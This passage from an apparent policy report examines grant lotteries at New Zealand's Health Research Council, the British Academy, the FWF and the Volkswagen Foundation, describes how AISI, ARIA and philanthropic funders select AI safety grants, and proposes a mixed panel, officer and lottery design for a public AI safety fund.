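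| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 | 65% |

The main obstacle for applicants was the panel, which rejected 78% of applications. Only 30 proposals lost a draw, nearly half of them in the first year. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money to fund every proposal in the pool, so none lost. Leaving out those two rounds, chance decided the outcome of 67 proposals, or 17% of all applications, well above the Swiss figure of 6%.

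Voting before the draw can put small schools of research at a disadvantage. In Gillies's imaginary field, 60% of researchers follow one approach and 5% another. If assessors vote yes only for their own approach, a proposal from the large school would get at least two votes out of three 65% of the time, and one from the small school 0.7% of the time. The draw then gives proposals that pass the vote equal odds, which leaves this 90-fold gap unchanged.

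The council's criteria may reduce this effect. The council tells assessors that transformative research "may be challenging to accept", and an assessor can agree that an idea would transform the field if it were right without believing that it is right. An AI control researcher could vote for a new definition of agency on that basis. The same researcher would be less likely to vote that the proposal is viable, because the two schools disagree about which methods are likely to work.

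### The 2026 round

The Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2025) add a third criterion, that the research is likely to advance Māori health. Three assessors from a committee of about a dozen members judge each proposal, and a majority must agree that it meets all three criteria.

The council also stopped holding committee meetings. Under the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2025 Explorer Grant Application Guidelines* (2024), only proposals with unanimous support went straight into the pool. The committee discussed most proposals on which assessors disagreed, and any member could "rescue" another proposal by nominating it for discussion. In 2026 the assessors voted online and the majority decided. Members could no longer argue for an unpopular proposal, but a proposal with two supporters no longer risked rejection at a meeting. If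 Oxley is right that discussion makes panellists dwell on faults, the change may have helped more unusual proposals than it harmed. The change also left applicants without any feedback.

Two other changes affect who applies. According to the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *2026 Explorer Grants* page, researchers may now lead only one application each, down from two, and may spend the grant on salaries. Allowing salaries makes the scheme more useful to people without a permanent post, but the grant is still NZ$150,000, so paying them leaves less for equipment and materials.

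In the 2026 round, the University of Otago won eight grants worth NZ$1.2 million and the University of Auckland won seven worth just over NZ$1 million, according to Auckland's *HRC grants $1m plus to health researchers with innovative ideas*. One Otago project tests the common assumption that antimicrobial peptides, short molecules that organisms use to fight microbes, work because of their biological origin. It compares them with synthetic peptides that have the same chemical features. Another Otago project will develop a mouth spray containing mussel oil for ulcers caused by cancer treatment, following promising laboratory results. The first seems closer to the Health Research Council's definition of transformative research, which is "likely to be untested and lacking supporting data", but both had the same chance of being funded once assessors had approved them.

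The government is centralising research funding. A new body, Research Funding New Zealand, will eventually take in the Health Research Council's work, though there is no plan to suspend the council's rounds, according to *A new funding strategy for the science system* from MBIE, the ministry responsible for science. In October 2026 the government released five-year investment plans with which all public research funding is expected to align. The council is still working out how to align its current and future rounds with them, according to its *Government releases Pillar Investment Plans to guide science investment* (2026). If the plans' priorities determine which proposals are eligible, a draw will not protect unorthodox ideas that fall outside them.

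Science for Technological Innovation ran the other New Zealand lottery on Avin's list. It was one of the National Science Challenges, a set of government research programs that ended in 2024, and it drew lots for small exploratory "seed" projects in the physical sciences and engineering. Research on how New Zealand's lotteries work has focused on the Explorer Grants.

### Lotteries in the other three countries

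The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, relies much more on chance. Since 2022 its fellows have only checked whether applications for its Small Research Grants meet a quality threshold, and a draw has selected the winners from those that do. About 60% of applicants reach the draw, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The academy has extended the trial to 2028 and added a draw to a second scheme, which gives seed funding to early-career researchers.

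The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) set up its 1000 Ideas program for research that would probably fail in its ordinary competitions. It offers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. The fund's scientific board first screens anonymous proposals to check that they are plausible and risky enough. An international jury then decides which of the remaining proposals deserve funding, and a draw settles some of the awards. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 7.5%, compared with 23% in the fund's main program. As in New Zealand, most applicants therefore lose before any draw takes place.

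The Austrian fund wants to support risky projects without putting researchers' careers at risk. Lead researchers must hold at least a half-time post that the grant doesn't pay for, so they have other work if the idea fails. The grant can't fund PhD students, whose prospects may depend on a single project. The rules also exclude anyone without a position at an Austrian research institution.

Lotteries in Germany have followed two different designs. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private funder, ran eight rounds of "Experiment!", a program for daring ideas, and introduced a draw partway through. The jury could still choose favourites directly, so a single round produced both jury picks and lottery winners. In the funding line that Luebber, Krach and colleagues studied, the draw came before peer review.

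### What applicants think of a draw

New Zealand's council surveyed its Explorer applicants, who were the first researchers anywhere to go through a government grant lottery. Liu and colleagues contacted 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019, and 126 (39%) replied. Of these, 63% considered a draw acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. Only 40% would accept one for other grants, and 37% would not.

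Respondents' opinions depended heavily on how they had fared. The council surveyed the 2019 applicants before announcing that year's results, so the outcome can't have influenced their answers.

| Group | Response rate | Accept a draw for Explorer Grants | Accept a draw for other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won the draw, 2013–2018 | 61% | 78% | 57% |
| Lost the draw, 2013–2018 | 36% | 60% | 0% |
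| Rejected by the panel, 2013–2018 | 24% | 44% | 25% |
| Applied in 2019, result unknown | 68% | 74% | 50% |

Among applicants who knew their results, winners were the happiest with the lottery and the most likely to reply, so the responses overstate its popularity. Of the respondents who applied from 2013 to 2018, 55% accepted the draw. If the three groups had replied at the same rate, and each group's opinions had stayed the same, the figure would have been about 50%. The 2019 group gives a better idea of what applicants think before they know their results, and three-quarters of them accepted the draw. However, they had all chosen to enter a lottery, and scientists who dislike the idea may never have applied.

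Only five people who had lost a draw replied, so the survey provides almost no evidence about the views of the group with the most reason to object. Three of the five still thought the draw was acceptable for Explorer Grants, and none wanted it for other grants.

In many of the comments, respondents set the condition that proposals in a draw be of roughly equal merit. Ten respondents suggested that if the council used lotteries more widely, it should let outstanding proposals bypass the draw. One critic asked, "Why not just use the rank?" The Explorer panels don't produce a ranking, but the objection has force because a panel that could have picked out the best proposals was never asked to.

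Anonymity was more popular than the lottery. In New Zealand, 89% of respondents approved of anonymity, although some doubted that it worked in such a small country. Austrian applicants also disagreed more about the draw than about anonymity. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that most Austrian grantees saw the draw as a supplement to scientific judgement, and that many interviewees thought ordinary competitions already contain "hidden randomness". The New Zealand figures are a reason to discount these views a little, because the grantees had been chosen by the draw or the jury.

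### Whether a draw saves work

In New Zealand, 75% of respondents said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent on their applications, although supporters of lotteries often argue that applicants will stop polishing their proposals once they know chance plays a part. Another 16% spent less time and 5% spent more. Most respondents (69%) also said the lottery did not affect how they approached or wrote the application. One who did change approach concentrated on showing that the project was transformative, because the panel wouldn't be ranking it against others.

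These answers fit Gross and Bergstrom's model, in which effort depends on how many proposals qualify for the draw. In the Explorer scheme, 22% of applications qualified and 14% received funding. Applicants had to beat nearly four-fifths of their competitors to enter the draw, so they had little reason to put in less effort. They estimated that an application took a median of ten days. If that was typical, researchers spent about 70 days writing applications for every grant the council awarded.

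A larger pool should save more effort per application, and the British Academy's pool is much larger. However, the academy received over 1,100 applications in its latest round, up from about 600 before the lottery. Each application would have to take about 45% less time to keep researchers' total application time from rising. The academy introduced the draw partly to make applying less time-consuming, but its announcement includes no measurements of the hours spent. The Swiss trial, which had much smaller draws, attracted no extra applications.

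If the British Academy's budget stayed the same, the growth in applications would also cut the success rate by nearly half. A funder should expect extra applications to take up some of the time saved by a simpler process, although some new applicants may have good ideas that they would not have submitted before.

Reviewers have more to gain, because voting yes or no is quicker than ranking. The academy's partner, the Leverhulme Trust, reports a lighter burden on reviewers, again without figures. Assessors still have to read every eligible proposal, but they save time by skipping discussions they no longer need.

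Drawing lots before review also avoids much of the reading. Luebber and colleagues estimated that the whole process cost less after the German funding line moved to this method. This is the most convincing case for using a lottery to save money. A program that receives several hundred proposals of similar quality might reasonably reject some before anyone reads them, but a program hoping to find a single exceptional project would be taking a large risk by doing so.

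### Who applies and who wins

A draw gives everyone in it the same chance, so switching to a lottery can change the mix of winners in only two ways. Different people may apply, or the draw may replace a ranking that had favoured some applicants over others.

The British Academy's figures suggest that researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage won a larger share of awards under the lottery mainly because they submitted a larger share of applications, with at most a small contribution from fairer selection. Before the lottery, they submitted 13% of applications and won 11% of awards. Afterwards, they submitted 19% and won 17%. If their success relative to everyone else had stayed the same, the rise in applications alone would have increased their share of awards to about 16%. The shares for Black and Black British researchers rose from 3% to 4% of applications and from 2% to 3% of awards,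 but these rounded figures are too small to analyse in the same way.

Both groups still win a smaller share of awards than of applications. The draw can't have caused a lasting gap, so it probably arises when fellows decide which proposals meet the threshold. The academy could check this by publishing the make-up of the pool. A gap at that stage wouldn't prove that the fellows were biased, but it would show which part of the process to investigate.

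Researchers who were independent or based outside Oxford, Cambridge and London won 87% of awards after the lottery began, compared with 85% before. The academy reports no corresponding change in applications, so this change seems to have come from selection, though a difference of two percentage points could easily be luck. All of these comparisons are also between the periods before and after the lottery began, without a similar scheme that kept its old procedure. Some of the change in who applied might have happened anyway as the population of British researchers changed.

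Luebber and colleagues found a larger share of women after the German funding line began drawing lots before review. The draw itself can't have favoured women here either, so the change must have come from who entered, how reviewers treated the proposals left after the draw, or something else that happened at the same time. Entering a draw takes less work than writing a full proposal, so a draw might attract people who have less time or doubt that a panel would choose them. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations.

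In Austria and New Zealand, anonymity makes the effect of the lottery even harder to isolate. A young researcher may have won because of the draw or because the jury didn't know which applicants were famous. Vingre and colleagues found that applicants' past citations mattered less for funding when a lottery was involved. Hiding applicants' names would have a similar effect, but an imperfect one, since members of the Austrian board may recognise a project by someone from their own country. The evaluators recommend that staff or an outside panel that can't identify the applicants do the first screening.

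### The randomised comparison in New Zealand

The first randomised study of how medical research funding affects a scientist's output compared winners and losers of the Explorer draws. It followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years, according to a summary by HERC, the health economics centre at Oxford University. The study reports its results as rate ratios, where 1 means no difference between the two groups.

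| Outcome | Winners' rate divided by losers' rate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

The intervals are too wide to conclude that the grants made no difference. The data are compatible with effects ranging from a one-third decrease in a researcher's publications to a 39% increase. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results "inconclusive" and the study a proof of concept.

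Judging by the width of the intervals, the study would have had an 80% chance of finding an effect only if grants increased publications by roughly 70% or citations by roughly 50%. Few people would expect that from a grant of NZ$150,000, which until 2026 could not pay for the researcher's time. An increase of 20% would be more realistic, but a study would need around 700 researchers to detect it in publications. The first seven Explorer rounds put only 86 proposals into the pool, and the 19 from 2016 and 2018 cannot be used to compare winners with losers in the same round because all of them were funded. At that pace, the council would need more than 50 years to reach 700.

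In a study of how to run trials of funding lotteries, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) stress that a funder has to consider the outcome it wants to measure, the available sample and the statistical power together. Publications and citations are easy to count, but they vary so much between researchers that a small trial is likely to miss a real effect. These counts also cover a scientist's whole output, so one extra paper from the funded idea would hardly show if the scientist also published ten from other projects.

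Publications are a particularly poor measure for this scheme because the council wants ideas that could change a field. One success among fifty grants might justify the program without affecting the average. A follow-up of 3.8 years is too short to recognise such a success, since the project itself can take up to two of those years.

The trial can't show whether peer reviewers' rankings would have chosen better projects than the lottery, because the panels didn't score the proposals.

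New Zealand's Marsden Fund supports basic research and selects proposals through ordinary panels, not a lottery. In *The effect of public funding on research output*, Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015) concluded that its grants modestly improved researchers' performance. Without a lottery, they had to assume that they could adjust for differences between winners and losers. They also found no systematic evidence that the panels' evaluations of second-round proposals predicted later success. This makes the assumption easier to accept, because the winners may not have been much stronger to begin with. It also supports drawing lots among finalists, though the evidence comes from only one fund.

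The British Academy's trial should eventually produce a more precise answer than the Explorer Grants. If 60% of 1,100 applications pass the threshold, one round puts about 660 into the draw, nearly as many as the rough calculation requires. Clarke and Adrian Barnett, who worked on the New Zealand survey and the earlier study of Australian panels, are analysing the results. Several rounds together could detect quite small effects, but the grants are small, so their effects may be small too. The academy extended the trial partly because its grants last up to two years, and three years of data weren't enough to judge the research. Results from the humanities and social sciences may also not apply to laboratory science or mathematics.

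### Whether the research is bolder

The Austrian evaluation is the most thorough study of whether a program with a lottery supports more unconventional work. Vingre and colleagues surveyed grantees and rejected applicants, interviewed 15 people and compared publication records before and after the awards. After winning, 1000 Ideas grantees combined research fields in more novel ways than unsuccessful applicants. Their citations also varied more than those of researchers in the fund's main program, as one would expect if some risky projects did very well and others failed.

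Most of this evidence concerns the program as a whole rather than its lottery, because the grantees include people the jury chose directly and the unsuccessful applicants include people the board or jury had rejected. To account for this, Vingre and colleagues compared how each group's publications changed over time, which works if both groups' publications would have changed in the same way without the grants. That is less certain for applicants at a turning point in their research, as many with radical ideas may have been.

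The evaluation also reports that novelty counted for more, and past citations for less, when a lottery helped decide who was funded. The citation result makes sense because a draw ignores an applicant's record, but the novelty result is puzzling because a draw ignores novelty too. The jury may have put more novel applicants into the pool, or the draws may have happened to favour them. Vingre and colleagues treat these estimates as indicative because few proposals reached the draw.

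Grantees said that their projects were unconventional and that most of the ideas would not have gone ahead without the program. Successful applicants could be expected to say this, since the program exists to fund ideas that nobody else will. Their reports of failure are more informative, because researchers gain little by admitting failure. In the evaluation, around a fifth of grantees said that their original approach had not worked as planned, and Vingre later put the share of projects that missed their original objectives at about a quarter. Many of these projects led to new methods or better questions, and most grantees had no trouble publishing their results.

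A failure rate of 20–25% is not very high for a program that asks applicants for the "courage to fail". Perhaps the board and jury still preferred projects that looked likely to work, or researchers described a change of direction as a success. The rate would be easier to interpret if compared with that of the fund's ordinary grants. If a fifth of those also fail to go as planned, 1000 Ideas has not taken on much extra risk.

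The evaluators calculate that the fund has invested €16.3 million in the program and that its projects have since attracted €47.5 million from other sources, nearly three euros for each euro invested. This ratio can't be called a return on the investment without a comparison group, since researchers good enough to win one competitive grant will often win others and might have received some of the €47.5 million anyway. Applicants who lost the draw would provide a fair comparison, because the jury had judged their projects fundable too. There are still too few of them for a precise estimate, but the fund could start recording the funding they later win.

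Researchers can compare projects that the Volkswagen Foundation's jury chose with projects that won the draw in the same year. If the two groups did equally well, the jury's favourites would have been no better than the fundable proposals it left to chance. Comparing rounds before and after the draw began would be less informative, because the applicants and the jury could also have changed.

None of these funders has shown that a lottery leads to bolder research independently of anonymity, small grants and a call for risky ideas. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) could separate these influences by anonymising proposals in its main program, or by adding a draw to a scheme whose reviewers know the applicants' identities. Instead, according to its response to the evaluation, it intends to keep 1000 Ideas as a separate program with small grants, anonymous review and "the possibility of partial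 randomization". How many of the recommended improvements it makes will depend on its budget for 2027 to 2029.

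## How alignment grants are selected now

Funders of AI safety research don't appear to have adopted these lotteries. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the main philanthropic funders all rely on staff and invited experts to choose grants, and none of their published procedures includes a lottery at any stage. A small fund could have used one without attracting attention.

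### The Alignment Project, step by step

AISI's Alignment Project accepted applications for its first round from 30 July to 10 September 2025. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. They also linked to a career profile and listed their five most relevant research outputs, so reviewers knew who was applying, which the New Zealand and Austrian lottery schemes hide.

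After checking eligibility, AISI passed the expressions of interest to experts called research sponsors. The sponsors judged relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" (tangible outputs with a route to practical use) and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had three or four weeks to improve their proposals with a sponsor, who commented on methods, risks and budget.

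AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that sponsors don't sit on the panel that assesses full applications, to avoid "advocacy bias". That panel makes recommendations, and a Selection Board Panel decides. AISI's later account mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board, which may be the same two bodies under other names.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

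The first stage eliminated about seven in eight applicants, and the second eliminated 41 of the remaining 101. Keeping sponsors off the final panel prevents them from voting for proposals they helped to write. But a sponsor who favours one school of research can help it more at the first stage, by deciding which proposals reach the panel.

The first stage was also meant to be quick. AISI's timetable left one week between the deadline and the shortlist, or over 160 applications per working day. The sponsors may have started on early applications before the deadline. They may also have taken longer than planned, since AISI had hoped to notify applicants in November, and *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the funding on 20 February 2026. A quick reading may be enough to reject weak proposals, but picking the best eighth requires choosing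 among good ones, and NIH reviewers hardly agreed about those.

An application has to pass all five criteria. A proposal with an independent 80% chance of passing each one would pass all five only about a third of the time. Requiring all five disadvantages proposals that are strong on some criteria and weak on others. A new definition of agency, for example, might be highly original but fail on actionability because nobody can yet name a practical use for it. AISI's reviewers probably didn't interpret actionability narrowly, since AISI told applicants it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work, and the funded projects include mathematics and learning theory. AISI also said it would judge expressions of interest "holistically", which is hard to reconcile with five separate pass marks.

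The criterion about the team creates a similar difficulty for newcomers. AISI invites researchers who have never considered alignment, but it warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. Eminent outsiders can evidently still win grants. One grant went to a team that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who plan to apply the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. A less established economist with the same idea might have struggled to convince a sponsor.

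AISI gives unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, although those on the shortlist have already had a sponsor's advice. Applicants may revise a proposal and resubmit it in a later round, but it is unclear when that round will open. In February 2026 AISI expected to open the next round that summer. By August it considered a similar program unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run further academic grant programs, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, has the same two stages and uses research sponsors, according to AISI's *Grants*. The next program may well follow the same design.

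### What a list of priorities does

Before applying to the Alignment Project, researchers could read AISI's *Our priority research areas*, which arranges the areas by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. On the form, applicants had to choose the area that best fitted their proposal. AISI suggested that they use the problem statement to explain why their project mattered to its priorities, which were also part of its criteria for relevance and actionability.

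AISI accepts ideas that aren't on the list, but applicants who propose one have to use part of the 500 words to argue that the problem belongs in the program, which applicants working on a listed problem don't have to do. Presumably some researchers will switch to a listed topic and others won't apply, so the sponsors will never see their original ideas.

Some areas on the list have much more detail than others. AISI warns applicants not to read this as a sign of importance, because it mostly reflects what the institute and its collaborators have worked on so far. But a researcher new to alignment will find it easier to write a convincing proposal in an area with clearly described subproblems and recent papers to build on. For further ideas, AISI refers applicants to lists by Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which develop the AI systems that the research is supposed to make safe, and by Redwood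 Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control.

Open Philanthropy stated its preferences more openly in its 2025 call, marking eight of its 21 research areas as favourites. It also held purely conceptual work to a higher standard, so researchers knew before starting such a proposal that the odds were poor.

The length and terms of a grant also influence what people propose. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for projects across the coalition of funders. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. A team testing defences against backdoors can plan around milestones more easily than a mathematician who doesn't know which definitions will be useful.

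Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter, so the people who write the list of topics for a call for proposals are already choosing between schools of thought, though they may never sit on a review panel. A public funder is still entitled to decide what kind of research it wants, and a vague call would waste applicants' time.

### ARIA's programme directors

ARIA, which also backs the Alignment Project, lets its programme directors choose projects and uses reviewers only as advisers. Under the procedure in ARIA (2024), an applicant first submits a concept paper of up to three pages. The director and at least one external reviewer assess it, and ARIA then encourages or discourages a full proposal. The director and at least three other experts, two of them from outside the agency, review each full proposal.

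Reviewers score each criterion and then give the proposal an overall score, which reflects their general view and is not an average of the criterion scores. The reviewers meet the director to discuss every proposal, but no reviewer can advance or reject one. The director then puts together a portfolio, defends it at a selection meeting and sends it to ARIA's chief executive for approval.

Like program officers at some American agencies, a director can therefore fund a proposal that divided its reviewers or reject a good one that duplicates another. ARIA also expects proposals to "spike", meaning to be strong on some criteria and weak on others. ARIA could fund work on the new definition of agency that might fail AISI's actionability test if a director thought its originality made up for that weakness.

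But it could do so only if ARIA had a suitable programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offers £20 million for cybersecurity projects that use AI to produce software with machine-checked proofs of its security. A theorist's proposal that had nothing to do with verified software would be out of scope, however good the idea. The application has one stage, and proposals from teams building the software can be at most five pages long. The programme team must approve each team's target at the start and again in every eight-week cycle, so ARIA keeps making choices after it has awarded the money.

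Nora Ammann, who directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, has spent nearly a decade working on how to make the development of advanced AI go well, according to the programme's page. A director with that background can understand proposals that a general panel might not, but is also likely to have firm views about which approaches are promising. The evidence on whether giving directors discretion improves selection is mixed, and none of it comes from alignment funding.

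ARIA now reviews applications to the programme in quarterly batches and may fund none in a given batch. By contrast, a panel with a fixed number of awards often funds the best proposals it has, even in a weak round. Directors can also support ideas outside their programmes through separate grants called opportunity seeds.

### Philanthropic staff and their critics

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, asked for 300 words at the first stage of its 2025 call, a quarter of what AISI allows, so rejected applicants lost very little time. The short format suited proposals on familiar topics better. Someone planning a new backdoor experiment could rely on staff to know the background, while someone with an unfamiliar theory had to explain both the theory and why it mattered in the same 300 words.

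The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many smaller grants, has assigned each application to one fund manager, who scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold. The fund has raised this threshold over time from about 2 to 2.9. As on other panels that average scores, one opponent can block a grant. For example, scores of 5, 5 and −2 average 2.67, which is below 2.9. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on several recommenders, and applicants can see the recommenders' anonymous comments and reply with one round of questions.

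In 2025 the head of a US advocacy group published a long criticism of how these funders work, after several of them had turned the group down. The main charge was that they judge applications informally, without written scoring rules, so outsiders can't tell why one project won and another lost. The critic's rejection letters had no scores and little explanation. The critic also looked up the staff at five leading funders and found almost nobody with grantmaking experience outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Most had research backgrounds, which might make them more comfortable funding other researchers, some of whom they knew.

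The critic wanted funders to publish their criteria and the points each was worth, and to explain in writing whenever they departed from the resulting scores. In reply, one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund used formal criteria, and said that the fund deliberately included people with different principles. Another grantmaker feared that applicants would aim for the points instead of the purpose, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings if the funder counted meetings. A third had once hoped to compare projects by how much they reduced the chance of catastrophe, but had come to think that this was too difficult to estimate and that funders mostly have to rely on judgement.

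The criticism comes from a disappointed applicant and concerns advocacy and policy more than technical research. It is more convincing about openness than about accuracy. The critic's model was a scoring system for homelessness services, which awards points for measures such as the share of clients who gain health insurance. Alignment researchers have few results that a funder could count this way. A detailed points system might mainly reward track record, the criterion on which NIH reviewers agreed most, but it would at least show how much weight a funder gave track record, so that others could object.

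Some of the same criticism applies to public funders. AISI publishes its criteria, but neither it nor ARIA gives rejected applicants individual feedback. Open Philanthropy had also published criteria for its AI governance grants, such as a clear account of how the project would achieve its aims, though it applied them "holistically". Macroscopic Ventures, one of the five funders the critic examined, has since collaborated on a $10 million call for policy work, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. In the call, the funders explain what they look for in applicants and what they won't support.

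Informal judgement matters more when a few organisations provide most of the money. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes Open Philanthropy as the largest philanthropic funder in the field. It also discloses that Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder, so some of the journalism about AI safety grants depends on the same funder.

### Reviewers with something at stake

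Grant programs in any small field have trouble finding reviewers who understand a proposal and have no connection with its author. Suppose twenty people can properly judge work on the definition of agency, and a program receives fifteen proposals on it. If twelve of the twenty are applicants, their colleagues or their recent co-authors, eight remain. With three reviews per proposal, each of the eight would have to write five or six. The program could recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields, but it would lose some expertise.

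The Alignment Project's advisers show how closely connected the field is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, Sydney Levine, a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, one of the project's 60 grantees. AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, but doesn't say that they help select grants. It also says that it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. However, by guiding the research focus, advisers can influence which proposals are submitted, even if they don't review them.

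Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood, which runs on a $36 million grant. The next wave of philanthropic money, which Stan estimates at $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings, so donors may have a financial interest in companies whose products their grantees examine.

ARIA has the strictest published conflict-of-interest rules. Its directors may not see proposals from anyone with whom they have a real or apparent conflict, and another director decides on those proposals. ARIA excludes its board members and advisers from funding decisions, and bars staff and their families from applying.

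Conflict-of-interest rules cover jobs, money and personal relationships, but they can't remove a reviewer's commitment to a rival approach. A control researcher who considers agent foundations a dead end has no conflict in the usual sense and may be giving an honest expert opinion. A program that excluded everyone with a strong opinion about which approaches work would have few alignment researchers left to review proposals.

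Laboratories that help pay for a program may have a conflict of interest in how it selects projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence selection and only allows the program to fund more projects that reviewers have already approved. If so, the money paid for about twelve more projects of average size. However, AISI's guidance lets each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria and doesn't specify how these scores affect the final decision. A laboratory could therefore score research that helps its products above research likely to expose their faults.

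Industry has more control when it runs the fund itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, awards grants through its AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists eleven grantees from calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. Even independent reviewers could only have chosen from the proposals those calls attracted.

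## Designing a public grant program for AI safety research

A government fund for AI safety research could divide its budget among a peer review panel, program officers and a lottery. Some applicants will propose routine tests of a backdoor defence and others will try to define what an agent is, and few selection methods suit both. The fund would also need rules for dangerous proposals, AI-written applications and slow decisions, which cause problems under any method.

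### Which method suits which proposal

A panel can rank proposals best where researchers agree on methods, as they do about testing backdoor defences. But researchers who share methods still disagree about proposals, and Cole, Cole and Simon found no more agreement in physics than in the social sciences. Although a panel's 30 favourites may be no better than the next 30, scores do contain some information. Li and Agha found that better-scored NIH grants earned more citations even after controlling for the applicant's record. A panel should therefore fund the proposals it feels sure about and not rank the rest to fill the remaining awards.

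Program officers suit work that needs steering or speed, which an annual competition handles badly. An officer can commission a set of test models that several grantees need, or pay for a quick study of a fault just found in a newly released AI system. But relying on an officer risks letting one person's view of a divided field decide who gets money. In the NIH training program that Ginther and Heggeness studied, selection by staff was worse than selection by review score at identifying future independent researchers. A funder can reduce the risk by giving officers a small share of the awards, hiring them from different schools of thought and publishing their reasons.

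A lottery suits proposals on which competent reviewers disagree by school of thought, such as a definition of agency that agent foundations researchers admire and control researchers consider pointless. However, a funder that can see such a split could give each school its own budget and let its members rank the proposals from that school. This would use more of the reviewers' knowledge than a lottery does, and is probably the better choice for a school with dozens of active researchers. It fails for a school of five people who have all applied, and for an idea that doesn't belong to any school yet.

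The Volkswagen Foundation faced a similar choice in its "Experiment!" program, where a jury of eight to ten people couldn't cover every niche discipline. According to *Research funder's handbook*, by Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, the foundation preferred a draw to quotas because a draw didn't require it to know in advance which groups its jury was overlooking. Each juror already had a wild card, or golden ticket, for one proposal, but jurors used it in only a few cases, so a funder probably can't rely on golden tickets alone to get unpopular work funded.

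Staff also have to distinguish a split between schools from ordinary disagreement. Suppose two control researchers and two agent foundations researchers review a proposal, and two of the four score it highly. Even if the scores were random, both high scores would come from the same school a third of the time, because two of the six possible pairs of reviewers share a school. Four scores are too few to tell a split from ordinary disagreement, so staff have to read the reviews. A lottery makes sense if the reviewers disagree about whether the problem is important, but if one of them thinks a proof contains a mistake, somebody should check it.

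### A program with 60 awards

Suppose a program receives 800 applications and has money for 60 awards, roughly the size of the first round of the Alignment Project. It could proceed as follows.

| Stage | Who decides | Proposals considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for competence and hazard | Readers and security specialists | 800 | 200 continue |
| Direct awards | Panel | 200 | 30 funded |
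| Officers' awards | Program officers | 170 | 10 funded |
| Entry to the draw | Reviewers from several schools | 160 | 80 enter, 80 rejected |
| Draw | Chance | 80 | 20 funded, 60 not funded |

The 80 proposals left out of the draw are competent, but reviewers from every school thought them unimportant. The 80 in the draw have strong support from at least one school, and each has a 25% chance of an award. People still choose two-thirds of the winners directly. The officers can make their ten awards as soon as screening ends, so urgent projects don't have to wait for the panel.

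The proportions are a judgement. A program limited to experimental work on current models could let the panel award nearly all the money, while one devoted to new theory might double the share awarded by lottery.

### How low to set the entry bar

A lottery includes only the proposals that pass screening, so if screeners reject whatever looks strange, only conventional proposals can win. In New Zealand, the panel rejected 78% of Explorer Grant applications before the draw.

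Suppose the 800 applications consist of 40 strong but unorthodox proposals, 160 good proposals in familiar areas and 600 weak ones. Two readers who work on other approaches judge each proposal independently. Each reader approves 50% of the unorthodox proposals, nearly all of the familiar ones and 10% of the weak ones. The funder could require both approvals, accept either one, or send split decisions to a specialist in the proposal's approach, who approves 90% of the strong proposals and 10% of the weak ones.

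| Screening rule | Strong unorthodox proposals that pass (of 40) | Weak proposals that pass (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers must approve | 10 | 6 |
| One approval is enough | 30 | 114 |
| A specialist decides split cases | 28 | 17 |

If all the unorthodox proposals that survived review entered the draw and each had a 25% chance of winning, two or three would win under the strictest rule and seven with the specialist. The specialists would have about 130 extra proposals to read from these two groups. The approval rates are invented, so they can't prove that this rule is best, but they show why a funder shouldn't simply accept a single approval, which would let in 114 weak proposals. The rule also depends on the two readers having different blind spots. If both come from the same school of thought, they will tend to reject the same proposals, and no specialist will see them.

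The questions screeners consider matter as much as their votes. They should ask whether the applicants state a clear problem, whether the method contains an error that would make it fail, and whether the team could do the work. They shouldn't ask whether the problem is important, because the schools of thought disagree about that.

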